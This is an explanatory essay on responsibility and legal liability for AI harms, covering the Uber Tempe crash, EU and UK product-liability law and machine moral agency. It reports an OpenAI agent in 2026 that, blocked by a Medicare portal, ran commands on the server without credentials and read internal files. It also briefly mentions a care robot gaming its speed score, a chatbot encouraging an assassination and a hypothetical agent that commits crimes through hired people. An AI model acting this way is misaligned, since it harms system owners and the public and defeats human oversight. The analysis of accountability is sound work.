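Developers also decide how their systems' decisions are explained, and many people, including Nadella, have called for AI to be transparent. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that some explanations could make it harder to hold developers responsible. They mean explanations that a system produces after a decision, often with extra software, when nobody can follow the original calculation.

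Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan, with the explanation that the applicant would have been approved if she had earned £3,000 more. The program now seems to have acted for a reason, as a person would. On Scanlon's account, blame responds to the reasons behind what somebody did, so people may begin to treat the program as a proper target of blame. The explanation also makes the refusal look partly like the applicant's own doing, since it implies that she could have changed the result. But she may have no way to earn more, and the explanation doesn't include why the bank chose that threshold. Because the developer controls what the explanation includes, it can use the program or the applicant as a scapegoat.

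The people at risk in this argument are those subject to a decision, whom Lima and colleagues call "patients", rather than the bank staff who use the program. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite evidence that people blame a system more when it seems capable and intentional, but they do not report an experiment in which adding an explanation reduced the blame on a developer. They call for models that people can understand directly and for binding rules that prevent developers from escaping responsibility, and they do not recommend withholding explanations. The bank could also help by explaining its own choices alongside the program's, since the applicant's complaint may be about the threshold rather than the calculation.

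### The moral crumple zone

The person nearest to a machine can also take blame that belongs elsewhere, by accident or by design. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

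One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling. They made a serious mistake, but blaming only them would leave the misleading panel in place.

Awad and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*. Participants read about cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore respond too weakly to faults in automated cars.

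People can also be blamed more for a mistake when the machine they work with got the answer right. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*). In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it. That difference may be reasonable, because the doctor had ignored a warning. But even if a system gave many false alarms, a doctor who dismissed an alarm that turned out to be correct would have the same damaging record.

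### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car that Uber had equipped to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to prevent further ones and does not decide guilt, published its report in 2019. It reconstructed the last few seconds:

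| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | It changed its classification several times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
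| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although people often do this in cities. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

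Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked away from the road for about a third of the trip and for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had no safety plan for the tests, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of such tests and noted that Herzberg was impaired by drugs and crossing outside a crosswalk.

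Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea fits who was prosecuted better than who had control. Vasquez could have watched the road and braked, and watching was her job, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had asked one person to stay alert for hours in a car that rarely needed her, which people do badly. The company could have kept the second operator, checked the cameras inside the car more often or left the car's factory braking system on. An operator who is at fault can still serve as a crumple zone if blaming her draws attention away from the company's decisions.

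### When nobody fits the punishment

In Tempe, at least somebody was at fault. John Danaher, who later defended some responsibility gaps, considered the harder case where nobody may be at fault in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). When somebody causes serious harm, people want to see a wrongdoer suffer for it. Robots will cause more such harm as they take over more work. But Danaher argues that a robot cannot deserve punishment, and that the people who made or used it may have done nothing to deserve it either. People then want someone punished when nobody deserves it, which he calls a "retribution gap".

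Neither compensating the victim nor punishing a blameless engineer can close such a gap. Danaher thinks people may punish a scapegoat, or lose confidence in the law if it punishes nobody. He also sees an opportunity for critics of retribution to argue for other responses to harm.

Psychological research gives Danaher's starting point some support. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people assigned punishment mainly out of a desire for retribution, even though they overestimated how much they cared about the benefits of punishment. Lima and colleagues also cite evidence that people who cannot find an intentional agent to hold responsible will infer that something else acted intentionally. But the low blame ratings in their own bail study are a reason for caution, since the desire to punish may be much weaker when people have no obvious victim in mind.

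The claim that no human will deserve the blame is the more doubtful step. It is true if everybody took reasonable care, as they may have done with Tom's robot. But in Tempe, several parties were at fault and prosecutors pursued only one. Someone can therefore be made a scapegoat even when there is no retribution gap, and the remedy then is to investigate the others better rather than to develop a new theory of punishment.

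### The agent in the Medicare portal

In a 2026 case from Australia, by contrast, public criticism fell almost entirely on the developer. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research public spending on medicine. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who said that the portal had blocked the agent but the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

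OpenAI later said in an email to Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The email said the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names.

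Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on November 23:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems to Services Australia |
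| September 11 | The agency's staff noticed the email |
| September 15 | They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learned of the incident |

OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing old test and training runs, which it had started doing after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It notified the agency 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after recording it. Albanese made the incident public on September 24. He called the delay unacceptable and said investigators would also look at why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

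In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, travelled to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the company's response "not good enough" and said it should have told those affected much sooner. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had learned that an early warning with partial information is better. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

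That last admission weakens his reason for waiting. OpenAI did not need a full account of the agent's behaviour to tell Services Australia that its server had a serious weakness. The agency could not fix the weakness until it knew about it, and anyone else who found it in the meantime could have exploited it.

The hearing also corrected a September statement by Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles, who had said that the agent's contacts with three other government websites appeared normal and involved only public information. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public. It had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

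The government also had delays to explain. Nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the message to the prime minister's office. During that time, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. He may have wanted time to secure the system, but the released messages show that staff were also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first. The public learned of this only because a senator requested the documents.

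Parliament therefore got an explanation it could judge, which is much of what public accountability requires. Consequences have been harder to get. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that the agent broke no current law. However, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked him about this on November 10.

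That day the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned but has not published in full. It plans to create a new regulator and make incident reporting compulsory, and will consider making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Cybersecurity minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall* says the government will probably introduce a bill in parliament in early 2027.

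Head Topics adds that companies reporting incidents promptly will probably receive some protection from penalties. Some developers at fault would then be punished less, but Australia knew about the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it.

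## How does the law assign liability for a learning system?

People hurt by a learning system usually have three ways to sue for compensation. They can claim that somebody was careless (negligence), that a product was defective (product liability), or that an employer is legally responsible for what its staff did (vicarious liability). The details differ between countries.

Suppose David's care home buys a newer lifting robot, which keeps learning after the sale. It scores each lift by how soon the resident is standing, and adjusts itself to improve the score. Most of the residents it lifts are fairly agile, so over eight months it learns to start pulling before their feet are flat on the floor. Then it lifts Ruth, who is frail. She falls and breaks her hip, and her treatment costs €40,000.

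| Route | What Ruth must prove | How a defendant could use the robot's unpredictability |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody who owed her a duty of care was careless, and this caused a foreseeable kind of injury | No reasonable developer would have expected the robot to learn this |
| Product liability | The robot was defective, and the defect caused her injury | The robot was safe when David bought it, or nobody could have discovered the defect |
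| Vicarious liability | An employee wronged her in the course of their work | The robot pulled too early, and no employee did anything wrong |

### Negligence

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test of carelessness. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

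*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose the developer has 1,000 robots in use, and a sensor that checks the resident's footing would cost €50 a year per robot, or €50,000 in total. Four residents fall each year without the sensor, and only one would fall with it. At €40,000 a fall, the sensor would prevent €120,000 of harm a year, so leaving it out is careless. The calculation depends only on the number of falls, so it doesn't matter that the developer could not have known Ruth would be one of the residents who fell.

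Ruth still has to show that a reasonable developer would have thought of the danger. She has a good argument, because this developer rewarded speed and left footing out of the score, and engineers have known for years that learning systems exploit such omissions.

Two classic British negligence cases show how much liability can depend on how the harm is described. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp in, and it exploded and burned him. He won because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker accidentally knocked a cover into a bath of molten chemicals. The heat changed the cover chemically and made the liquid erupt, burning another worker. He lost because nobody then knew this could happen, although a splash would have been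 foreseeable. Ruth's fall looks more like the burn in *Hughes*. If a company had been sued in 2024 over a chatbot that turned malicious after training on insecure code, it would have compared itself to the defendant in *Doughty*.

### When no employee did wrong

If a human carer had pulled Ruth up too early, the home would have had to pay for the carer's carelessness. The home may not be liable in the same way when a robot makes the same movement. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of lawyers and judges that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports its view that AI is not a legal person and cannot owe duties, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. Ruth could therefore sue the home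 if a carer had seen the robot pull too early the day before and used it anyway.

Replacing staff with machines can therefore leave an injured person worse off, even if the machines make the same mistakes. She has to prove that the home was careless in choosing the robot, that the developer was careless in designing it, or that the robot was defective.

Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had handed it part of the work of rejecting applicants. The alleged agent is Workday itself, so the judge did not have to decide whether a program can be an agent. She has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

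### Chatbots in court

Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page on the site that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to give him the reduction.

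Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. In February 2024 the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. Moffatt won without having to explain why the chatbot had made the mistake, though the decision doesn't bind other courts.

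His claim is for negligent misrepresentation, which English law calls negligent misstatement. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce treats negligent misstatement and defamation as the main common-law routes to liability for a chatbot's false statements, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*.

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after a journalist received ChatGPT output falsely stating that he was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected the claim in May 2025. The journalist hadn't believed the output, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Walters argued that releasing a system known to make mistakes was careless. The court disagreed, partly because he had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. Air Canada could have checked its chatbot against one page of fare rules, but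 OpenAI could not have checked every sentence ChatGPT might produce about every living person. A defendant that knew a kind of failure would happen is therefore negligent only if it also failed to take a reasonable precaution.

Also in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

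### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has since passed a statute barring the kind of argument Air Canada made. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* reports that some developers had attempted this defence.

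The law is simple, but its power is less clear. A defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, argue that somebody else was at fault, and raise any other defence. The California Legislature (2025) clarified this in amendments about six weeks before the governor signed the bill. The law also gives Ruth no new claim, so she would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

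Under the statute, the developer in Ruth's case could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the robot taught itself the behavior, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the robot would teach itself. Both arguments rest on much the same facts, but Ruth can answer the second with evidence about scores, tests and earlier falls. The statute is most useful against a defendant who hopes to end the case before anyone looks at that evidence.

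### Europe's new rules on defective products

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, Ruth would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The Directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies put on the EU market or into service from December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the EU corrected this date, which was a day later in the original text.

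Software counts as a product whether it comes on a device or through the cloud. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells somebody else's system under its own name. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for it. Information is not a product, so a chatbot's bad advice is hard to classify, because the chatbot is software but its answer looks like information.

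A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, including some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the ordinary behaviour of children. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product safe by listing every conceivable side effect. Under the Directive, a manual therefore passes only part of the responsibility from the manufacturer to the operator, which is less than Matthias thought. A warning that the robot may pull early, for example, would not protect its developer.

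The European Parliament and Council also require courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The preamble adds that if a company's design lets a product develop "unexpected behaviour", the company should still have to pay for any harm that results. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and Ruth must still prove a defect. A robot that learned to lift slowly in the mornings might surprise its developer without being any less safe. However, people are entitled to expect that a lifting robot won't learn to start before their feet are on the floor.

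The developer might reply that the robot was safe when David bought it. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within their control. A manufacturer that can send out updates has control, and the developer of Ruth's robot sends one every month. Matthias's elevator manufacturer also argued that its elevators had changed themselves since installation. That argument would fail under these rules, but the executive would still lose because the Directive does not cover a missed business deal.

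If the developer had no way to update the robot, the excuse might still work. Ruth could then argue that the design was defective from the start because it put no limit on what the robot could learn.

Continued learning can also bring an older machine under the new law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that the new rules may apply to an older product if it is substantially modified after the starting date. Under the Directive, an AI system's learning alone can count as such a modification. Unless other safety rules set a different test, the modification must both change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee and increase the danger or create a new one.

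### Proving a defect inside a neural network

Ruth cannot see the robot's parameters, and would not understand them if she could. Once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. The court must then presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer does not disclose the evidence.
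- The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent this sort of injury.
- The robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, Ruth needs to show only that a defect is likely, and does not have to explain how the robot works. Suppose the logs show that the robot never started early in its first month, but did so in 300 of 2,000 lifts in the month before her fall. That would probably be enough. The developer may then try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a faulty clock had made 300 normal lifts look early.

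Germany has gone further on disclosure. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will also be able to order suppliers, software providers and safety authorities to produce evidence, even when they are not being sued. If a party is concerned about its trade secrets, a court-appointed expert can examine source code or training data before the other side sees it.

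### Defects nobody could discover

The most important defence for a learning system is the "development risk" defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer cannot argue that its own engineers had not read the research. If the manufacturer still controls the product after the sale, the relevant period continues, so a company that keeps updating its robots has to keep up with new findings.

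In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge considered known but undetectable defects under a law based on the old Directive. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood was infected, but for much of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The judge held that once the risk was known, the authority could not use the defence merely because it could not identify those bags. If courts read the new Directive in the same way, a developer that knows its robots sometimes learn dangerous shortcuts will not escape liability merely because it could not tell which robot would learn one. The defence would have fitted emergent misalignment better before researchers discovered it, when the risk itself was unknown.

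The European Parliament and Council left this defence partly to national governments. Finland has long excluded it and will continue to, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Ruth's chance of compensation for a truly new kind of failure could therefore depend on which country she lives in.

It could also depend on how quickly her country acted. National governments had until December 9, 2026 to write the Directive into their own law. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its Act on October 27. In Ireland, the responsible department said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published draft on December 4. One private party normally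 can't sue another under a directive until the state has put it into national law, so if Ruth's country was late, she would probably have to rely on the old rules.

### Purpose, misuse and planned changes in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or critical infrastructure, and to AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* lists risk management, logging and human oversight among these duties. The "provider", the company that develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, must carry out most of them.

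The provider's duties depend largely on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider must assess the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If the developer sells its robot for lifting people from chairs, it should expect a carer who is alone at night to try it on a resident who has fallen. It does not have to prepare for a use that nobody could reasonably predict, though it must keep monitoring the system after the sale.

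A provider might describe a narrow purpose and leave everything else to its customers, though the misuse test limits this to some extent. But a customer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can legally become its provider. An employer that starts ranking job applicants with a general-purpose chatbot would take on a provider's duties, although it knows far less about the model than the company that trained it. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers already have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to find the risks.

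The AI Act, like the FDA's predetermined plans for medical devices, has to deal with systems that keep learning. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the law. For a high-risk system that keeps learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. For example, the robot's developer might specify that lifting speed can vary between two limits. This would cover any speed the robot learned within those limits, but not a change in which it learned to ignore the resident's feet. A developer therefore has a reason to describe its planned changes broadly, but a broad plan could also help Ruth's case, because any mention of early pulling would be strong evidence that the developer had foreseen it.

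The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until they apply, an injured person seeking compensation cannot gain a presumption of defect from a breach of these duties, though other safety rules may still help her.

### Losses without an injury

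The product rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. They do not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells such an agent under its own brand in the EU will be liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, but not for money it loses. Jake Moffatt could not have used these rules against Air Canada, nor could an applicant refused a loan by a biased program.

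The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would still have required fault, but would have helped claimants by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate about AI liability in the European Parliament that October. Socialist and Green members wanted liability rules for AI companies. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak said that if a phone charger explodes in your house, "we never call it innovative", and the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

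The law now covers an exploding AI product in much the same way as an exploding charger. The case for new rules is stronger for people who have lost money or opportunities, because they would have to prove carelessness inside a system they cannot examine. The AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and gives regulators power to enforce them, and it does not by itself entitle a rejected loan applicant to compensation.

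Italy has filled part of the gap itself. Mondaq reports that under a decree in force since September 30, 2026, a court can order disclosure of logs and risk documents in any claim for damage from the use of AI. If there was a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that it caused the damage unless the defendant proves otherwise. A company can be liable even if its system has a certificate of conformity.

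Great Britain still uses the rules it adopted in 1987, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks usually cover AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is consulting on changes from October 8, 2026 to January 14, 2027. Its *Product liability* page says it provisionally proposes to include software and AI systems. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) describes another of its ideas, which differs from the EU's approach. In exceptionally difficult cases, the defendant could either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50% of the usual amount, or take on the burden of disproving it. Ruth might then get about €20,000 quickly, without either side paying experts to argue about a neural network. But a developer that knew from its own records that the robot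 was defective could use the same option to halve its bill, unless the court raised the damages.

### Crimes without a guilty mind

Compensation rules can do without fault more easily than criminal law can. When an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, there may be nobody with the guilty state of mind that serious offences usually require.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical AI agent that is given a lawful goal, decides to commit a crime to achieve it, and hires people through online job platforms to do the physical work. Each person might do one harmless-looking job, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building. Ordinarily, someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime is guilty of that crime. But here the planner is a program, which cannot have a guilty mind in law, and the user wanted nothing illegal.

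Encouragement raises the same difficulty. Under English law, anyone who intentionally encourages a crime can be guilty of it, and very little encouragement is enough. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the court said that a man told of a plan to kill his wife would be guilty if he answered "oh goody". Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he meant to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. It replied that this was "very wise" and that he could do it. He then broke into royal grounds with a crossbow. A human friend who wrote those messages would probably have been an accessory. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for the crime, but did not consider whether its makers were liable.

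*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes several new offences. People who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards would be guilty of an intentional crime. Users and the people an agent hires would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public and systemic risks. Recklessness seems a sounder basis for most of these offences. A user who gives an agent his credit card and turns off its safeguards, knowing what agents sometimes do, has chosen to take the risk. Someone the agent hires to carry a parcel knows the least about the plan, and convicting him without proof of fault would repeat the injustice of other strict liability offences.

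Italy's decree avoids the problem by punishing an earlier decision. It is now a crime to omit legally required safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk AI system if this endangers life or public safety. Prosecutors need not prove that anyone intended the eventual harm. Developers can be guilty whether the omission is intentional or grossly negligent, though gross negligence carries a lower penalty. Companies can face fines and bans on public contracts. But the crime depends on what the law requires, so it will probably have limited use until the AI Act's postponed duties apply.

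### The case for and against strict liability

Pure strict liability would make the developer pay for every injury its robot causes, even if the robot has no defect. The EU's rules are milder because they require a defect and allow the development risk defence, but the main arguments for and against liability without fault apply to both.

One argument for holding the developer liable is that it can bear the loss more easily. If 1,000 robots cause four falls a year at €40,000 each, the developer can cover all of them by adding €160 a year to the price of each robot. Ruth would have to find €40,000 alone. According to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026), British law adopted no-fault liability partly because manufacturers can spread losses through insurance or prices, and partly because injured people find it hard to prove what went wrong. Proving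 this is even harder when the product is a learning system.

Strict liability also changes incentives. After the developer fits the footing sensor, one resident still falls each year. The developer would owe nothing for that fall under negligence, since it took reasonable care, but it owes €40,000 under strict liability, so it keeps looking for a better sensor. It may also stop selling robots to homes where a simple hoist would be enough. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that negligence rules encourage people to take care but do little to discourage them from doing too much of a risky activity. This applies well to companies that put learning systems into every product they make.

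It can be fair to make a careful developer pay for bad luck. Somebody has to bear the cost, and Ruth was careful too, while the developer chose to sell a machine that keeps changing and earns money from it. Paying Ruth's bill does not label the developer a wrongdoer, as a criminal conviction would. The objection that the developer is treated unfairly is stronger when the injured person shares the fault, and the Directive lets courts reduce compensation in that case.

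A more serious worry is that strict liability for machines can discourage innovation that would prevent injuries. Suppose carers in a home injure 3.65 residents a year and robots would injure 1.46. If each injury does €40,000 of harm, the carers cause €146,000 of harm a year and the robots would cause €58,400. If only a quarter of the injuries carers cause involve negligence, the home pays €36,500 in compensation. If the developer must pay for every robot injury and adds the cost to its price, the home pays €58,400. The home would therefore save €21,900 by using carers, even though they injure more residents. Requiring proof of a defect reduces this distortion, because the developer would not have to pay for some of the robot injuries.

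The effect on research is harder to predict than either side in the European Parliament suggested. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. Those companies made ordinary goods, so we can infer little from the study about how high liability costs would have to be before AI developers innovated less.

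The hardest choice is who should bear the loss when a system fails in a way nobody knew was possible. The development risk defence leaves that loss with the injured person. Removing the defence would shift it to the developer, which would have to buy insurance against something no insurer can price with confidence. The Law Commission provisionally wants to keep the defence. The EU's rules also allow governments to create funds for people who cannot recover compensation from anyone, preferably without using public money. Germany's parliament has asked its government to examine a privately financed fund. If developers of learning systems paid into such a fund, it could pay for the treatment of someone in Ruth's position even when no developer could have discovered the defect.

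## Could a machine be a morally responsible agent?

Ruth can have her treatment paid for under the law without anyone deciding whether the robot that pulled her up too early did anything wrong. Most people would say it did not, because a machine is not the sort of thing that can do wrong. Philosophers disagree about what machines lack, and some think a future machine could have everything that moral responsibility requires.

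A responsibility gap is not itself a reason to blame a machine. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a hurricane does not become responsible for the damage it does just because nobody else is. He holds that anything we blame must have moral agency, knowledge and control, much as we require of a person. He sees no reason why electronic hardware should prevent a machine from meeting these requirements. Some critics deny that machines are agents. Others accept that they are agents but deny that they grasp moral reasons, feel anything or act freely.

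### Whose goals are they?

A minimal agent uses information to pursue goals. List walks to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. A lifting robot likewise estimates where the resident is sitting, has a target position for her, and uses motors to move her there.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that many such systems are moral agents. In their view, whether something is an agent depends on the level at which we describe it. At the level of its motors, the robot is a set of electric currents. At a higher level, an observer can check for the three features in Porter's reconstruction of the argument. The system is interactive if it and its surroundings affect each other, autonomous if it can change its state without an outside prompt, and adaptable if experience can change the rules by which it changes state. Floridi and Sanders count anything with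 these features as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Their examples include organisations, some learning systems and programs that filter email.

However, they do not blame these agents. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, explains that they separate agency from responsibility because a machine can be the source of a harmful act but lacks the "psychological component" that blame requires. In later work, Floridi describes accountability as being the source of an outcome, a much weaker sense than the usual one.

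Porter objects that a malarial mosquito also qualifies as a moral agent under Floridi and Sanders's definition. It responds to its surroundings, moves about unprompted, adapts, and can kill a child, but nobody thinks it acts immorally. She argues that they treat the cause of a harm as its moral source. They could reply that they never meant to blame the mosquito, and that their definition helps people trace harm through networks of humans and machines. But then a machine can count as a moral agent whether or not it can be at fault.

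Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that a computer's intentionality, meaning the way its states are about things in the world, depends on its makers and users. On this view, a number in a care robot's memory means "the resident is seated" only because engineers designed the robot that way and carers use it that way. The robot would have no goals or beliefs of its own.

One reply is that a goal can come from somebody else and still belong to the agent that pursues it. In Porter's example, an employer tells a worker to make 100 widgets a day, and this becomes the worker's own goal. List similarly argues that parents help to make their children who they are, but an adult's actions are still her own.

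The other reply is that treating a group as an agent can help explain what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something is an agent if we can predict its behaviour well by attributing beliefs and goals to it. List treats such success as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. Economists explain what a company does by attributing goals to it, which gives us some reason to think it has them, just as we have reason to believe in gravity because physicists need it to explain things. Attributing goals to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, taken as a group, doesn't help explain anything, so they are not a group agent.

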